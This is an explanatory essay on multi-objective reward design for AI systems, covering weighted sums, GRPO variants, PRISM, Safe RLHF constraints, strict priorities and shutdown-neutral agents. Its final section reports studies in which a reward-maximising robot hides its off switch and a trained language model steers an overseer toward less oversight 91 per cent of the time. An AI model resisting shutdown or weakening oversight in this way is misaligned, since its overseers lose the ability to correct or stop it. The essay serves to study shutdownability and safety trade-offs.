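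Learning a set of policies takes a lot of computation, and most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives. Most studies use two to four, whereas one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. A method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues needs less computation. It trains a separate copy of a model for each objective, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. Training one policy for each of many weightings also saves effort, but it still misses the mixed day, because none of the weightings selects it.

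Choosing at the end is also harder when several people have to agree. Alice and Bob could vote on the policies, but voting takes time, and voting systems have well-known problems.

### A curved utility function

A designer who knows what counts as a good balance can build it into a non-linear function of the returns. Vamplew and colleagues describe two such functions that researchers have used to treat people fairly, with one objective for each person. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher, each full day scores 3 and the mixed day scores 4. The Nash function takes the geometric mean of the returns, so each full day scores 0 and the mixed day again scores 4.

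An advantage of the Nash function is that its rankings don't depend on the units. An equally weighted sum ranks a day that scores 9 and 1 above the mixed day, but doubling all the scores for company reverses that order. The Nash function ranks the mixed day higher in both cases. However, its rankings do depend on where each scale starts. If we add 10 to every score for company, it ranks the day that scored 9 and 1 higher.

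Either way, someone still has to choose the function, and its shape determines the trade-off. Learning also becomes harder, because the function applies to the day's totals. Whether the robot should clean or talk at noon depends on what it did in the morning, so it has to keep track of that.

### Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models usually still add up the rewards. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the multi-objective methods it covers as forming a calibrated weighted sum. For example, the developers of Kimi k1.5 added a weighted length reward to the model's other rewards.

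The way a training algorithm adjusts this sum can also hide how much better one answer is than another. GRPO takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the average for its group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the adjusted scores are −0.71 and 0.71. The scores are the same if the better answer earns both rewards, even though its lead is then twice as large.

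Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA adjust each reward separately and then add up the results, so the better answer gets 0.71 for earning one reward and 1.41 for earning both. They report that this method did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME problems, its accuracy was up to 6.3 per cent higher than GRPO's for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3 per cent higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and more of the answers stayed within the length limit.

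*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers whose weighted sums are equal, while adjusting each reward separately generally can. This is a drawback only if the sum leaves out something that matters, because a designer who wants to maximise the sum should treat answers with equal sums alike.

Adjusting each reward separately also changes the weights. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and four have the right format. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes being correct count about 1.5 times as much as having the right format, even if the designer gave them equal weights. On another question, format could count more. The trade-off therefore depends partly on how rare each kind of success is, as well as on the designer's weights.

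The weights also may not work as intended. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Giving the easy reward only if the answer reached a threshold on the difficult one worked better. For example, a short answer might earn a bonus only if it is also correct. This gives correctness some priority, and the trade-off then depends partly on the threshold.

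Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the rewards apart for longer. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns the answers to avoid, namely those that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose the next token, PRISM combines the scores that the policies give it:

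combined score = a₁ × (score from policy 1) + a₂ × (score from policy 2) − c × (score from the negative policy)

where a₁ + a₂ − c = 1. With a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 and c = 0.5, a token with scores of 2, 1 and 3 gets 0.75, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 0 gets 1.5. A user can change a₁ and a₂ without retraining.

Liang and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for following a format. The next table compares PRISM with GRPO on the summed reward, using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

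| Model | Correct, summed reward | Correct, PRISM | Correct and well formatted, summed reward | Correct and well formatted, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29% | 33% | 6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28% | 29% | 21% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 30% | 32% | 27% | 29% |

The large gain for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came mostly from formatting. The model followed the format on 17 per cent of the questions after training on the summed reward and on 81 per cent after training with PRISM. The 3B model gave more correct answers before this training (34 per cent) than after either method.

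Liang and colleagues also report an overall score that combines GPQA with an easier test, ScienceQA. On this score, PRISM beat the best alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points for the three models. The 8.0, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, appears to be a mistake, because the paper gives PRISM's GPQA average as 58.45 but the three results behind it average 47.6. Correcting the average reduces PRISM's lead to about 2.6 points.

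PRISM still uses a weighted sum, despite the paper's title. Its formula comes from maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for doing badly on any one of them, while staying close to an earlier version of the model. The penalty can favour a balanced answer that would not be chosen using the sum alone. The weights still determine the trade-off, but the user can set them after training. Memory and computation grow with the number of rewards, since every policy has to score every token.

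### Can helpfulness buy off safety?

A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is dangerous because a high enough usefulness score can offset a severe safety violation.

A weighted sum lets gains on other criteria make up for a loss of safety. *STAGE* (2026), a study of training on many criteria, includes a baseline that scores responses on 15 criteria and gives each a weight of 1/15. If safety were one of 15 such criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, a fall from the best safety score to the worst would lower the total by 4/15. One extra point on each of four other criteria would make up for it. A very large weight on safety would rule out this exchange, but gains on other criteria would still outweigh a small enough risk of a violation.

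However, Bao and colleagues don't show by experiment that this happens in trained models. They tested four models on 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. This suggests that models handle such cases badly, but the test didn't compare models trained with different objectives, so it can't show that a weighted sum is the reason. They present the test as a demonstration of a gap in evaluation.

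They also cite a finding that about 40 per cent of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had exploitable security flaws. The flaws could have other causes, such as flawed code in the training data.

Liu and colleagues found that an easy reward can crowd out a difficult one. Their experiment is closer to the one we would need, but its rewards were for things like accuracy and length. Liang and colleagues did train models for helpfulness and safety, and report that PRISM ranked first among the reinforcement learning methods. This is some evidence for keeping helpfulness and safety separate, although a better overall result doesn't by itself show that the weighted sum traded safety for helpfulness.

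### Constraints and learned penalties

Instead of giving safety a price, a designer can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes how Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, does this for language models. People judge the helpfulness and the harmfulness of responses separately, and the developers train one model to predict each. The language model then learns to maximise

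helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

where λ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. If average harm is above the limit, λ rises. If harm is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

A household example shows why a designer can't set λ in advance. The robot can clean quickly or carefully, and the householder will accept an average of one breakage every two days:

| Policy | Rooms cleaned per day | Breakages per day, many ornaments | Breakages per day, few ornaments |
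|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Quick cleaning stops being worthwhile when the penalty λ is above 2 in the house with many ornaments, and above 4 in the other house. A robot that uses λ = 3 would clean carefully in the first house but quickly in the second, where it would break twice as much as the householder allows. Enforcing the same limit therefore requires a different penalty in each house. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines both the reward and the constraint as averages over the starting states, so the penalty can also depend on where the agent starts.

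The problem can be simpler for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for a given penalty weight λ, the best policy is the original model with more probability on responses that score high after the penalty. The only remaining step is to find the λ that fits the harm limit.

A model can still exceed the limit after training with a learned penalty. At exactly λ = 2, quick and careful cleaning are equally good in the house with many ornaments, so the penalty doesn't determine how often the robot should do each. The best policy within the limit is to clean quickly on a random quarter of days, for an average of 7 rooms and 0.5 breakages.

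*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the limit. In the example, any λ above 4 then works in both houses. The paper's guarantee requires λ to be at least R/ε, where R is the highest possible reward and ε is the excess harm that the designer will tolerate. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ must be at least 100. In practice, the paper uses a moderate fixed value.

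Constraints express the trade-off as a limit. This is often an improvement, because a householder can probably say how many breakages they will accept more easily than how many clean rooms a vase is worth. But these methods limit the average harm. If one response causes 10 units of harm and 99 others cause none, the average is only 0.1. The limit caps how much harm helpfulness can offset, but harmless answers to some users can still make up for a dangerous answer to another.

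### Strict priorities

A designer who won't trade one objective for another can rank the objectives in strict order. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out which preferences require this. They start from Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a list of utilities, rather than a single one, can represent any preference that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, even if it violates continuity. The better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected utility on the first item in the list where they differ.

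One approach adds an axiom called Safety First, which says that there is an outcome so bad that any gamble with some chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. If preferences between safe outcomes still satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough to rank gambles: the probability of staying safe, and the expected reward counting only the runs that stay safe.

If an agent compares plans on safety first and uses reward only to break ties, it will choose a plan with a 99.1 per cent chance of safety and a reward of 1 over one with a 99 per cent chance and a reward of 100. If both plans were equally safe, it would choose the one with the reward of 100.

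To use this in reinforcement learning, they assume that past events don't affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. The two numbers then follow a version of the Bellman equation. If P is the probability that the future is safe and V is its expected reward in safe runs, adding a safe step with reward r in front leaves P unchanged and gives

new V = P × r + γ × V

The present step's reward is multiplied by P, because a later disaster would cancel it. With P = 0.9, V = 4.5, r = 2 and γ = 1, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 4.5 = 6.3, which is 90 per cent of a total reward of 7.

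Shakerinava and colleagues compare their approach, strict priorities, with constraints and penalties, using the example of a robot that has to walk past a dangerous area. With a penalty, the robot may cut through a corner of the area to save time. With strict priorities, it goes around the area, as it would under a constraint that allows no risk. If every route is dangerous, that constraint can't be met, but a robot with strict priorities would still take the least dangerous route.

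They also prove that one fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting state, which isn't generally true with constraints. The proof assumes that every objective is discounted. The probability of safety in the two-number version isn't discounted, so that case needs a separate argument. Discounting that probability would make the agent prefer a later disaster to an earlier one.

The order of priority now determines the trade-off, and it can be too strict. If running the vacuum cleaner adds a one in a billion chance of a fire, a robot with Safety First preferences would never run it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that people can't trade off, which may be uncommon. An agent that learns from experience also has only rough estimates of risk, so two options will almost never look equally safe. In 2015, Kyle Wray and colleagues developed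 a method that allows some slack in each objective before considering the next. This is more practical, but someone has to choose how much slack.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

All these methods either try to settle how the agent ranks its options or leave that to someone else. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley instead proposes leaving some options unranked. He suggests training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. They would still have preferences between runs of the same length, which would let them do useful work.

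Suppose the robot receives a reward of 2 if the householder switches it off on Friday and 10 if it runs until Sunday, and each is equally likely. Hiding the switch raises the chance of running until Sunday to 90 per cent, but the effort reduces its reward by 1 in either case. A robot that maximises expected reward would hide the switch, because doing so raises its expected reward from 6 to 8.2.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that under some further conditions an agent without preferences between lengths would instead compare options by adding up their utilities for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley calls this property Neutrality+. Leaving the switch alone gives 2 + 10 = 12 and hiding it gives 1 + 9 = 10, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

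Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward meant to produce such agents. The agent plays the same small game many times and earns less for repeating a length it has often chosen. With k possible lengths, the reward in game i is

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, c is the value of the coins it collects and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. If it has chosen the long run in both of its first two games, the best long run now earns 0.9 and the best short run earns 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is pick a length at random. Dividing by m means that a long run with more coins doesn't earn more than a short run with fewer.

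Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this reward on agents that collect coins in grids of up to 5 × 5 squares, where a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between episode lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected for the length it chose. On 200 new grids, agents trained with PPO scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Agents trained on an ordinary reward for coins scored 0 and 0.67. Cullen and colleagues think choosing at random may have reduced overfitting.

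They also trained Llama-3.2-3B on written versions of the game. On 1,000 new prompts, the ordinary model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The neutral model did so on 436 prompts, and on the other 564 it took the smaller coin and didn't press the button. The size of the larger coin varied across prompts, so a model that merely found the two options equally good should have switched to pressing the button as the larger coin grew.

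Another test used 100 prompts in which the models could influence a human overseer to reduce oversight. The ordinary model did this 91 per cent of the time and the neutral one 47 per cent, about the rate expected from a coin toss. An agent with Neutrality+ should have kept the oversight every time, because that option offered more for any given length. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test Neutrality+ directly, and plan to do so in environments where chance affects the outcome.

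*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that neutral agents can give up any amount of performance. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time even if pressing it leads to 100 coins instead of 1, yet it still gets the maximum score for usefulness. If only one of ten possible lengths led to the 100 coins, the agent would miss them nine times out of ten. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and the paper argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic resistance rely on substantial extra assumptions.

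Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and present neutrality as a safeguard in case an agent learns the wrong goals. Thornley argues that an agent with Neutrality+ would behave roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect when they die, and such a person can still get a lot done.

Such an agent does not trade off one length against another. It chooses at random whether to press the button, and the people who can switch it off decide how long it should run. But among outcomes of the same length it still maximises a single score, so the householder would have to decide how much cleaning is worth an hour with their father.
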